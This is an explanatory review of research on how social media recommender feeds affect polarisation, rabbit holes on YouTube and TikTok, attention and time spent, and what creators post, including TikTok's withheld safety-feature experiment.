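After clicking, the reader may also like or share the article. The site then updates the article's popularity and reorders the list for the next reader. Two settings control the update. The first, η, is the extra popularity that an article gains from a like or share. The second, λ, controls personalisation by reducing how much a click counts for readers in other political groups:

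popularity gained in the reader's own group = 1 for a click, or 1 + η for a click with a like or share

popularity gained in the other groups = (1 − λ) × the same amount

Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on an article and likes it. If η and λ are both 0, the article gains one point in everyone's list. If η is 100 and λ is 1, it gains 101 points in the list for left-leaning readers and none in the lists for centrist and right-leaning readers.

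The first experiment measured how people behave when the ranking does not respond to them. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans chose from randomly ordered lists of ten articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. All the articles in a list covered the same event. The researchers estimated β at 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to attract a click as the bottom one. People also preferred articles that matched their own position. Those on the extreme left and right said they would like or share about half the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

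In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed after each response. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others were fully personalised and gave likes and shares the reward of 100. D'Ignazi and colleagues report the average places of the articles, with 1 as the top:

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
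| Clicks only, everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Compared with the clicks-only popularity list, the personalised ranking moved extreme-right articles up by more than four places for right-leaning readers and down by one for left-leaning readers. It moved centrist articles down for all three groups of readers. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news.

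The process has four steps:

1. Readers with extreme views like and share more often than others.
2. The reward for likes and shares moves the articles they prefer up the list for their side.
3. Moderate readers on that side then find these articles near the top and click on them more often.
4. Those clicks help to keep the articles there.

Because the experiment changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, it cannot show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, each by itself increased extreme and polarised reading, and personalisation had the larger effect.

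Some of the "extreme" articles may have come from ordinary partisan outlets, because the researchers took their political labels from Ground News, a site that rates news outlets, and combined its "left" and "far left" categories into one. They did the same on the right. The participants also had to choose one article from each list, and they said what they would like or share without any friends or followers to see it.

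The artificial site is also simpler than a real feed. It ranked articles by the popularity they had built up, whereas X and similar platforms rank posts mainly by how each viewer is likely to respond. The large result depends on a reward of 100, far above the weights for likes and shares in X's code. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, where active users can also comment and respond to many posts. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can push extreme articles up a list, but it doesn't measure how strongly this happens on any real platform.

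It also left open whether the ranking or the reader is responsible. Both are needed for the result, because the ranking amplifies preferences readers already have. Researchers have argued for years about the same question about YouTube.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. Two early audits reached different conclusions. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that YouTube tended to favour mainstream media over radical and fringe channels. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations in 2020 and found paths to channels of the alt-right, a far-right movement.

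Both findings can be true, because a route to extreme channels may exist even if most recommendations lead elsewhere. An audit that finds the route does not measure how many people take it. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies of real viewers as showing that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many were already looking for such videos.

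Viewing records alone cannot isolate the recommender's effect, because they do not show what people would have watched without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched what the real person had watched next. Others, the counterfactual bots, started from the same history but followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups is an estimate of how far people's own choices depart from what the recommender alone would have given them.

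On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. Those on the home page changed more slowly.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender does not generally pull people towards political extremes, at least since the company changed it in 2019. But the histories the bots began with were partly the result of earlier recommendations, which may have helped form the tastes that the researchers counted as the person's own. A bot also can't become more interested in a subject by watching it. And an average could hide a small group of viewers whom recommendations do draw in, so *Examining the Role of YouTube Production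 and Consumption Dynamics* concentrates on people whose viewing did become more extreme.

Newer audits test more specific situations. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) covers YouTube's French news section in the months before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. Accounts with no viewing history ran 180 sessions a day, each time letting YouTube play four more videos after the first. Sessions this short can show which outlets YouTube offers a new user, but not a slow drift over weeks.

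For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), researchers ran YouTube test accounts from inside Kyrgyzstan with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. They recorded the home page, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately. This was sensible because Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the sidebar and the home page respond to a change in viewing at different speeds, so a result for one part of YouTube may not hold for the whole site.

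### Rabbit holes on TikTok

The findings about YouTube may not carry over to TikTok. YouTube viewers can subscribe to a channel or pick a thumbnail, so researchers have a record of deliberate choices. TikTok viewers make fewer such choices, so the system has to infer most of their interests from how long they watch.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts with different interests to watch the For You feed. Videos that matched an account's interest became much more common, usually within the first 200 videos. Zannettou and colleagues measured a median pace of 90 videos a day, at which a user would reach 200 in a little over two days. The feeds kept some variety, but it gradually declined. The more strongly TikTok amplified an interest, the fewer new hashtags appeared in the account's feed.

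That is evidence that feeds narrow, but "rabbit hole" also refers to feeds becoming more extreme. An account that likes baking videos and is shown more and more of them has a narrower feed, but not a more extreme one. The automated accounts also behaved more consistently than most people do. Real users get bored and swipe past many videos, so their feeds may narrow more slowly.

Narrowing matters more when the subject is distressing. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) audited TikTok to test what happens after a user searches for mental health content. Some accounts began with searches that expressed distress and others with searches for help. Then, for a week, some accounts engaged with mental health videos and others avoided them.

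How the accounts responded to videos affected their feeds far more than what they had searched for. Accounts that engaged with mental health videos soon had feeds full of them, whichever search they had started with. Accounts that avoided these videos saw far fewer, but still saw some. Those that searched for help and then engaged received more supportive videos at first, but TikTok also kept showing them potentially harmful ones, including material about suicide and self-harm.

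A likely reason is that when someone watches a video to the end, the data look much the same whether it comforted them or made them feel worse. Users can change the feed by avoiding the subject, but they have to do this when they may find it hardest to look away. The European Commission has made rabbit holes part of its case against TikTok.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful if someone watched them repeatedly. It did not announce that it was withholding this safeguard from some users to measure its effects. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, reported that TikTok switched it off for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. Carville's account is based on a confidential 2023 TikTok document that a court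 had sealed.

Companies often withhold a change from a small group of users to measure its effect. TikTok did this to find out whether its safer feed reduced daily users and other measures of activity. The test ran for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*.

The group included minors. One was a 16-year-old whose account entered the test in January 2022 and who died by suicide the following month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in the last two weeks of his life, an average of 540 a day. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break its rules, while almost 10% broke them. The document also recommended that future tests of this kind withhold a safeguard from less than 1% of users, for only seven days.

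TikTok told Bloomberg, which first reported the document, that the test was routine and that the company had since refined its testing. It also said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team agreed that such tests were common, but told Bloomberg that this one was flawed because the group was too large and TikTok should have left out minors and content such as videos about suicide.

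In October 2026 New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version of the app during a test. The company denied that this made the app less safe for them. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that the state also accuses TikTok of giving thousands of people, including teenagers and children, a non-working version of its tool for resetting recommendations.

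The teenager's viewing record is disturbing, but one case cannot establish that the feed caused a death. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with the safeguard on. A recommender system responds to what a user watches, so distress may have led to more of these videos, the videos may have deepened the distress, or both. The viewing record also leaves out other parts of the teenager's life that matter. TikTok reviewed this account because of what had happened, so it cannot represent the other 15 million or so in the group.

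The 73% figure also lacks a baseline. "Sadness or personal struggles" is a broad category, and we would need to know how common such videos were in other teenagers' feeds, with and without the safeguard.

TikTok's own experiment could provide part of the answer. Carville reports that the company selected the teenager's account at random. If it chose the whole group at random, comparing that group with the other 90% of users would show how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure to distressing videos. The comparison would not show the effect on users' health, which TikTok would have had to measure separately. In a letter to TikTok's executives, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the complete results, including any differences between the two groups (U.S. Senate, 2026).

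## Do feeds hold attention for longer than people want?

Critics often say that feeds capture attention, which may mean that people look mostly at whatever the platform puts first, that personalised recommendations keep people in the app for longer, or that heavy use weakens the ability to concentrate. Experiments support the claims about position and time spent, but the claim about concentration rests mostly on surveys. Spending longer in an app doesn't necessarily mean watching more than one wants to, because someone may spend an extra half hour there and be glad of it.

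### How position directs attention

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a post's place in a feed affects how many people choose it. In August 2025, the researchers showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a feed of posts that are doing well across the site, with ten posts in each screenshot. They rotated the order so that different participants saw the same post in different positions, and hid comment and upvote counts from some participants.

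Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. They then rated six of the ten posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and did the same with two more screenshots.

Participants picked the top post about 36% of the time and each post in the bottom half about 23% of the time. After allowing for differences between posts and between participants, the researchers estimated that moving a post from the top position to the bottom half cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this cut would turn a 36% chance into about 25%.

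Few participants seemed to know that a post's position had influenced them. Only 4.6% named it as a reason for their choices, while 94% named the content. Yet position mattered at least as much as interest in the topic, which raised the odds of choosing a post by about 40%. Participants rated a post as no more relevant, trustworthy or well made when it was at the top.

Chan and colleagues measured attention by what people chose from a still image, not by how long they looked. Because participants had to choose something, they may have read further down the list than they would when scrolling for fun. On TikTok or Reels, where one video fills the screen, position instead determines whether the user reaches a video before closing the app.

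### What happens without personalisation

The largest test of how personalisation affects time spent comes from India. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the experiment. Kalra worked with a platform of about 200 million users that resembles TikTok but also carries text and images, and calls it TipTop to conceal its identity. From February to the end of 2023, the company showed 1% of its users, about 2 million people, randomly drawn posts instead of personalised ones. Another 6 million kept the personalised feed for comparison. None of them knew about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour because of it.

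Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, the random feed reduced average time on the platform by 35%, from almost 7 hours to about 4.5. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, which suggests people also spent less time on each post. In a later survey, the users who had cut back most reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total screen time probably fell by less.

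Part of TipTop's 35% drop probably reflects how poor random posts are rather than how well the personalised feed holds people, because a random feed draws on everything people post, including much that hardly anyone would choose. The drop may be smaller when a personalised feed is compared with a better alternative. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate that ranking titles by popularity would reduce engagement by 12%, and that an older method of personalisation would reduce it by only 4%. Netflix offers films and series, so these figures may not carry over to short videos.

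One of two smaller studies of TikTok itself, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), followed 88 users through a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and had more control over their use, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change may have come from being in a study or from the novelty of the new feed.

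*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union. Switching off personalisation reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health. In their seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that the algorithmic feed raised engagement.

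A platform can also lengthen sessions by recommending videos similar to what someone is already watching. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) built a short-video site with 1,000 popular clips in five categories and asked 30 students to use it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. On two of the days, the recommendations beside each video came from that video's category, and on the other two they came from all five. Half the students started with the similar videos and the rest with the mixed ones.

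| Median per student | Mixed recommendations | Similar recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one video's page | 34 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Videos watched per session | 23 | 25 |
| Total watch time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |

Total watch time rose by 54%, mostly because students watched each video for longer. They went straight from one video to another recommended one 73% of the time when the recommendations were similar and 66% when they were mixed. This gives a platform a commercial reason to let feeds narrow, although a study of 30 students on an experimental site is weak evidence about TikTok. The students also had to click on the next video, whereas TikTok's users swipe to whatever comes next.

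### How a feed can hold people who want to leave

These experiments measure time spent, which is ambiguous. When people use a feed less and enjoy it less, as in the study of 88 TikTok users, it could mean that they lost something they valued or escaped something they found hard to stop using. Time and preference also conflicted on Twitter. People spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed in the company's own experiments, but the users Milli and colleagues surveyed liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

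Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically how a feed can hold people's attention for longer than they want even if the company cares only about their happiness. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it either way.

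In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a planning self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking about it. If it doesn't, the planning self decides whether to stay. The planning self eventually has enough, but the user can leave only when a video fails to hook the impulsive self. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a video to the planning self.
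- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the planning self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are:

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to the planning self = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

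In both formulas, the part with q covers the videos that the planning self wants, and the part with p covers the videos that the user watches after that. The user loses W on each unwanted video, because they could have been doing something else.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so that each wanted video brings a net gain of 0.5. The company starts with a feed of which the user wants ten videos, and then tries some changes:

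| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Videos of more lasting interest | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish videos | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 0, as the user stays away | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 videos to 14 whether the company makes the feed more interesting or more moreish. The more interesting feed leaves the user better off, while the more moreish one removes most of the benefit of visiting. The company cannot tell from session length alone which has happened.

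With the most moreish feed, a visit would be worth 5 − 9 = −4, so the planning self would decide not to open the app. If the company raised p gradually, sessions would lengthen to 15 videos, at which point a visit would be worth zero, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreish videos, such as very funny clips, can still be worth the user's time. If a change raised p from 0 to 0.5 but also raised the value of each video, v, from 1.5 to 1.8, the user would watch 11 videos and gain 7 instead of 5.

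In a TikTok audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an account searched for sports betting, watched videos about it and skipped everything else. Betting then made up 89 of the next 200 videos in its feed. A person who enjoys betting and a person trying to give it up could leave the same viewing record, and the company couldn't tell from that record which of them was watching.

The model does not measure how moreish any real feed is. It also treats the planning self's wishes as what the person truly wants, which is debatable. Someone may plan to watch a documentary, watch comedy clips instead and not regret it. Viewer surveys such as YouTube's give a company some of the evidence that session length does not provide.

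### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for signs of such a conflict in real behaviour. In 2020 they ran a randomised experiment on how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They temporarily paid some participants to use these less, and gave some a way to limit their own future screen time.

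Participants who had received payments continued to use social media less after the payments stopped. The researchers take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app today makes a person use it more later. The limits participants set for themselves also reduced use substantially. The researchers take this as evidence of self-control problems, because people who always did what they had planned would have no reason to restrict themselves. In a policy brief, Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of social media use to habit and self-control problems together.

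That share depends on their economic model, and the experiment did not include TikTok. It also did not vary the ranking, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from recommender systems. People can also lose track of time in a web browser, which has no single feed.

Later evidence on habit is mixed. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. If use is a habit, those who stopped should have used Douyin less afterwards, but their use did not change significantly. Those who had only switched off personalisation did use it less, and they reported working or studying more efficiently.

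The feed itself can also cause a change in use to persist. On the Chinese app that Luo and colleagues studied, bedtime videos raised total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. The researchers attribute this to the feedback loop. When a feed adapts to its users, an apparent habit may partly result from the system repeating what worked before.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

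People may also stay on an app they dislike because their friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked how much students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone on their campus to leave together.

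An early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, from 2023, gives the average amounts:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

The average TikTok user is $28 worse off than if nobody on their campus had the app. Yet the same user would have to be paid $59 to give it up while everyone else kept it, which is the usual economic measure of what a product is worth. Being the only one without TikTok must therefore be about $87 ($59 + $28) worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer not to exist.

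In the early version, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off. In the 2024 version, the shares were 60% and 46%, according to the newsletter article *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*. So more than half of Instagram's users were not worse off, even though the average was negative.

Bursztyn's registration describes the TikTok scenarios in one of the three studies as hypothetical, and people may answer differently when their own money is at stake. Students also had to imagine a campus without the apps, which few of them had experienced. Some may have offered to pay because they thought the apps harmed other people. The results may not hold for older adults, whose social lives are less likely to revolve around one campus.

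A social trap of this kind doesn't require a personalised feed. A student who stays on Instagram for fear of missing out would have the same reason to stay if the feed were chronological. Changing the ranking might make their time on the app more pleasant, but it would not let them leave without losing touch with everyone else.

### Short videos and concentration

Many people worry that quick, constantly changing videos make it harder to concentrate on other things. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use of short videos was associated with poorer cognition overall (r = −0.34), poorer attention (−0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41).

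Like a rank correlation, the coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. For attention, that share is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14%. According to an article in Reason (2025), the meta-analysis found no link with reasoning ability and only weak links with language and memory. Few studies had tested these abilities, though.

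The result also depended on how researchers measured use. According to Silicon Canals, time spent on the apps was only weakly linked to cognition, while scores on questionnaires about compulsive use were linked to it much more strongly. This weakens the claim that the videos do the damage. People who say they cannot stop watching are already reporting poor self-control, so their lower scores on a measure of inhibitory control are unsurprising.

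A correlation also cannot show what causes what. Suppose students who watch four hours of short videos a day score lower on an attention test than students who watch half an hour. The videos may have weakened their attention. But people who find it hard to concentrate may prefer videos that require little concentration, and poor sleep or stress could lead to both more viewing and lower scores. All of these would produce the same correlation, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

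*Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 29 Austrian students in which heavy users had a weaker electrical brain response to rare images, a sign that they may have given them less attention. But the researchers grouped the students by their existing habits, so the brain measurements don't show whether heavy use caused the difference or the difference came first.

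*Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* (2026) surveyed the same university students three times. Those who consumed more music through short videos tended to have poorer attentional control later, and those with poorer attentional control tended to consume more later. Each may contribute to the other, although something the surveys did not measure could still explain both.

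Experiments support the worry less strongly than the surveys do. In the Douyin experiment, neither four weeks without personalisation nor four weeks without the app measurably changed participants' cognitive ability. This is a more direct test than any survey, but four weeks may be too short to undo years of use, and any effects may have been too small to detect.

*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (2026) reports two experiments on remembering to do something at the right moment, such as taking a cake out of the oven. Watching short videos reduced accuracy in one experiment, but in the other it made no difference when participants had only one cue to remember. A lapse soon after watching could be a passing distraction rather than a lasting loss of concentration.

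Ebster and colleagues judged the evidence on people aged 25 and under to be poor. Of the 42 studies in their review, 88% surveyed people at a single point in time, and none used logs of what participants had watched. The reviewers rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and of the other 30 as very low. Short videos may affect concentration, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

Some critics focus instead on what the feed rewards. *How TikTok and Instagram hook Gen Z* (Index on Censorship, 2026) argues that creators have three seconds to hook a viewer, so a story that takes longer to explain has little chance of spreading. That could be true even if feeds did not weaken anyone's ability to concentrate.

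### The case against the word "addiction"

Regulators and researchers both use the language of addiction. *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Breaks the Law* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reports that the European Commission reached a preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaks EU law. Allcott and colleagues use "digital addiction" to mean the combination of habit and self-control problems. By that definition, someone who snacks every evening and wishes they didn't would also have something like an addiction.

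A clinician diagnosing addiction would look for serious harm and for use that continues despite it, and long viewing time doesn't establish either. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) examines whether TikTok usage records could identify behavioural addiction, and notes that it is unclear how much of the harm depends on the amount of use and how much on its quality. For example, someone who watches for three hours a day could be a lonely teenager who can't sleep or a person learning to cook.

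Researchers also disagree about what counts as problematic use or addiction. The studies that Ebster and colleagues reviewed used 15 different questionnaires to measure it, and their thresholds for excessive use ranged from two to seven hours a day. Estimates of how many people are "addicted" to short videos can therefore vary widely with the questionnaire used.

Kleinberg and colleagues have another reason to distinguish moreishness from addiction. In economic models of addiction, past use changes how much a person gains from using the product again and how much they suffer without it. Their own model requires only that a feed be hard to leave in the moment.

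The Douyin users who stopped completely for four weeks ended up with poorer mental health than the comparison group. This resembles withdrawal, but it does not necessarily mean they were addicted. They had also lost a source of entertainment and perhaps of contact with friends, and their use afterwards was much the same as before.

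## How do likes, shares and reach change what people post?

People can see how many views, likes and comments their posts get, and many use these numbers to decide what to post next. Ranking affects the numbers because it determines how many people see a post, so a feed can influence what people make as well as what they watch.

Suppose a food critic posts two videos about the same restaurant, one calm and one angry. The ranking system shows the calm video to 500 people and the angry one to 1,000. Four percent of each video's viewers like it, so the calm one gets 20 likes and the angry one gets 40. The critic may conclude that people prefer anger, although viewers were equally likely to like either video. If the critic makes the next video angrier, the system has another angry video to recommend, and the cycle of ranking, reach and feedback starts again.

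The mix of posts can also change without any author changing style. If calm critics get few views and stop posting while angry ones continue, a larger share of the platform's videos will be angry.

### Learning from likes

Psychologists often explain this kind of adjustment as reward learning. A person expects a certain reward, compares it with the reward they receive and moves the expectation part of the way towards it:

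new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

Suppose someone expects 20 likes for a holiday photo and gets 50. The difference, 30 likes, is the prediction error. If their learning rate is 0.1, their new expectation is 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 23 likes. The prediction error is positive when a post does better than expected and negative when it does worse.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used a version of this rule to predict when people would post. They borrowed the idea from experiments in which rats can press a lever for food whenever they like. The more food the lever brings, the more a rat loses by pausing. Someone whose posts usually attract many likes also gives up more by waiting, but posting again straight away takes effort. The model includes both costs:

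prediction error = likes received − C ÷ τ − R × τ

Here τ is the time since the last post, C measures the effort of posting, and R is the average daily reward the person has come to expect. After each post, R changes by the learning rate times the prediction error.

For a given number of likes, the two costs together are smallest when τ, the gap between posts, is the square root of C ÷ R. If C is 18 and R is 2, the best gap is three days. If R rises to 4.5, the best gap falls to two days. The model's users gradually approach the best gap by trying shorter and longer ones and keeping to whichever works better, without calculating it.

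Lindström and colleagues tested the model on more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. These users waited about 18% less time between posts, or around eight hours less, when their expected reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps between posts were 8% to 18% shorter.

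Posting records alone cannot show that the likes caused this. For example, a gardener may both post more often and get more likes in June because the roses are out. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received fake likes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19.

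The Instagram users had all entered a photography contest in 2014, two years before Instagram announced its ranked feed, so likes can evidently influence posting without ranking. Ranking adds control over how many people see a post and can like it.

### Outrage and toxic posts

Lindström and colleagues studied only the timing of posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied content in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People whose outraged tweets attracted likes and retweets were more likely to express outrage later. They also adapted to the people around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and retweets had less effect.

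Theorists have suggested why outrage might respond so strongly to an audience. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of the psychology, argues that compassion for victims and the urge to punish wrongdoers evolved in small groups but often work badly online. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, outrage is partly a way of signalling status, and the engagement that moral posts attract gives people a reason to express more extreme views. It adds that researchers could simulate how platform incentives reshape what people say, but that the claims in this literature are not yet precise enough.

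A field experiment provides more direct evidence of how people respond when the posts they see change. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) had Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users install a browser extension. There were 742 participants, according to an article by one of the researchers in ProMarket (2025). For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile posts and comments, from a randomly chosen group. In an early draft, the researchers report that the extension classed 6.6% of the content displayed as toxic.

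The group with the cleaner feed spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that the group's own posts and comments became less toxic.

The second result suggests that toxicity is somewhat contagious. This may be because people copy the tone of what they read, or because they answer the insults they see. The experiment did not change the likes that participants received, so it tests the influence of other people's posts and not the reward-learning account. It also covered only text in a browser and did not include TikTok or Instagram.

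Given the first result, a platform that sells advertising could lose money by removing toxic posts, even if its users became more civil, because it earns less when people see fewer ads.

The experiment on TipTop, the Indian platform that replaced personalised posts with random ones, complicates the picture. It also reduced the sharing of toxic posts, and Kalra separates the reduction into parts:

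toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per post viewed × proportion of shares that are toxic

The 14% fall in posts viewed would by itself cut toxic shares by 14%, even if people were just as willing to share toxic posts. Kalra found that the fall in viewing contributed more to the reduction than any fall in the probability of sharing toxic content. Tastes also mattered, as people who had often engaged with greetings, such as the "good morning" pictures popular in India, were the least likely to share toxic posts during the experiment.

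When a platform reports that hostile sharing fell after it changed its ranking, the change may have made people less hostile, or it may only have made them use the platform less.

### Sharing without reading

Sharing gives a post more reach than liking does, but people can share an article without reading it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. People had shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. This was more common for politically extreme articles and for those that matched the user's politics.

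Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, such as on the newspaper's site. But 75% is high enough to suggest that many decided to share based on the headline and preview picture, so a publisher who looks at shares will learn mostly which headlines get people to share.

X's published weights also favor sharing over clicking, since an ordinary share counts ten times as much as following an external link. However, the Facebook data is at least six years old, and links matter less in feeds of full-screen video. On TikTok the video is the whole post, so the nearest equivalent to sharing a link without opening it is sharing a video before watching to the end.

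### How creators adapt

Likes and reach can directly influence only the minority of users who post. An old, rough rule of thumb, which Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* applies to AI video, is that 90% of users only consume, 9% edit or pass things on and 1% create. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (2024) found that the most active quarter of American adult users produced 98% of the public videos posted by American adults. About half of the adult users had never posted a video.

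A few very active people can therefore set the tone for everyone else. To address this, researchers who ran an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network similar to X, designed a ranking that moved "super-posters" down the feed (Northwestern University, 2026).

People who do post regularly worry constantly about going unseen. In *Want to be on the top?* (2012), an early study of Facebook's ranking, the media researcher Taina Bucher argued that Facebook's users faced the threat that nobody would see them, the opposite of the constant watching that had worried critics of surveillance. She argued that this threat led users to behave in ways the ranking rewarded.

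People can stay visible by copying posts that are already popular. On TikTok, a user can tap a video's sound and record a new video to it. Zulli and Zulli (2020), in *Extending the Internet meme*, argue that features like this make imitation the basis of the platform's social life. Instagram has a similar feature, and its Reels ranking is based partly on how likely a viewer is to visit the soundtrack's page, so a sound that others want to reuse can help a video rank.

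Creators also put the most striking moment first. The TikTok users studied by Zannettou and colleagues stopped watching more than half of videos before the end, so many viewers would miss a point saved for the last few seconds.

People also adapt by using coded language. Lorenz (2022) reported in the Washington Post that people were saying "unalive" instead of "dead" or "suicide" because they believed TikTok would suppress videos that used the ordinary words. Creators rarely know whether such beliefs are true. Someone who avoids a word and then gets a lot of views may credit the substitute, although the video might have done as well without it. A false belief about the ranking, such as the one about group reports on X, can change what people post as much as a true one.

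*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes how creators must choose a topic, a caption and a time to post while trends come and go quickly. Platforms now offer tools to help them. TikTok's Symphony Assistant suggests ideas and drafts scripts, and YouTube's Dream Screen generates material for Shorts. The researchers built a simulated platform partly to test whether such advice would make things worse when many creators followed it at once. A format may no longer be a good choice if an assistant recommends it to 10,000 people.

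### Videos made by AI

Generating a video takes far less work than filming one, which means a lower C in the model of Lindström and colleagues. If C falls from 18 to 4.5 while R stays at 2, the best gap between posts shrinks from three days to a day and a half. Nobody has tested the model on people who post AI-made videos, but many of them seem to rely on posting many videos.

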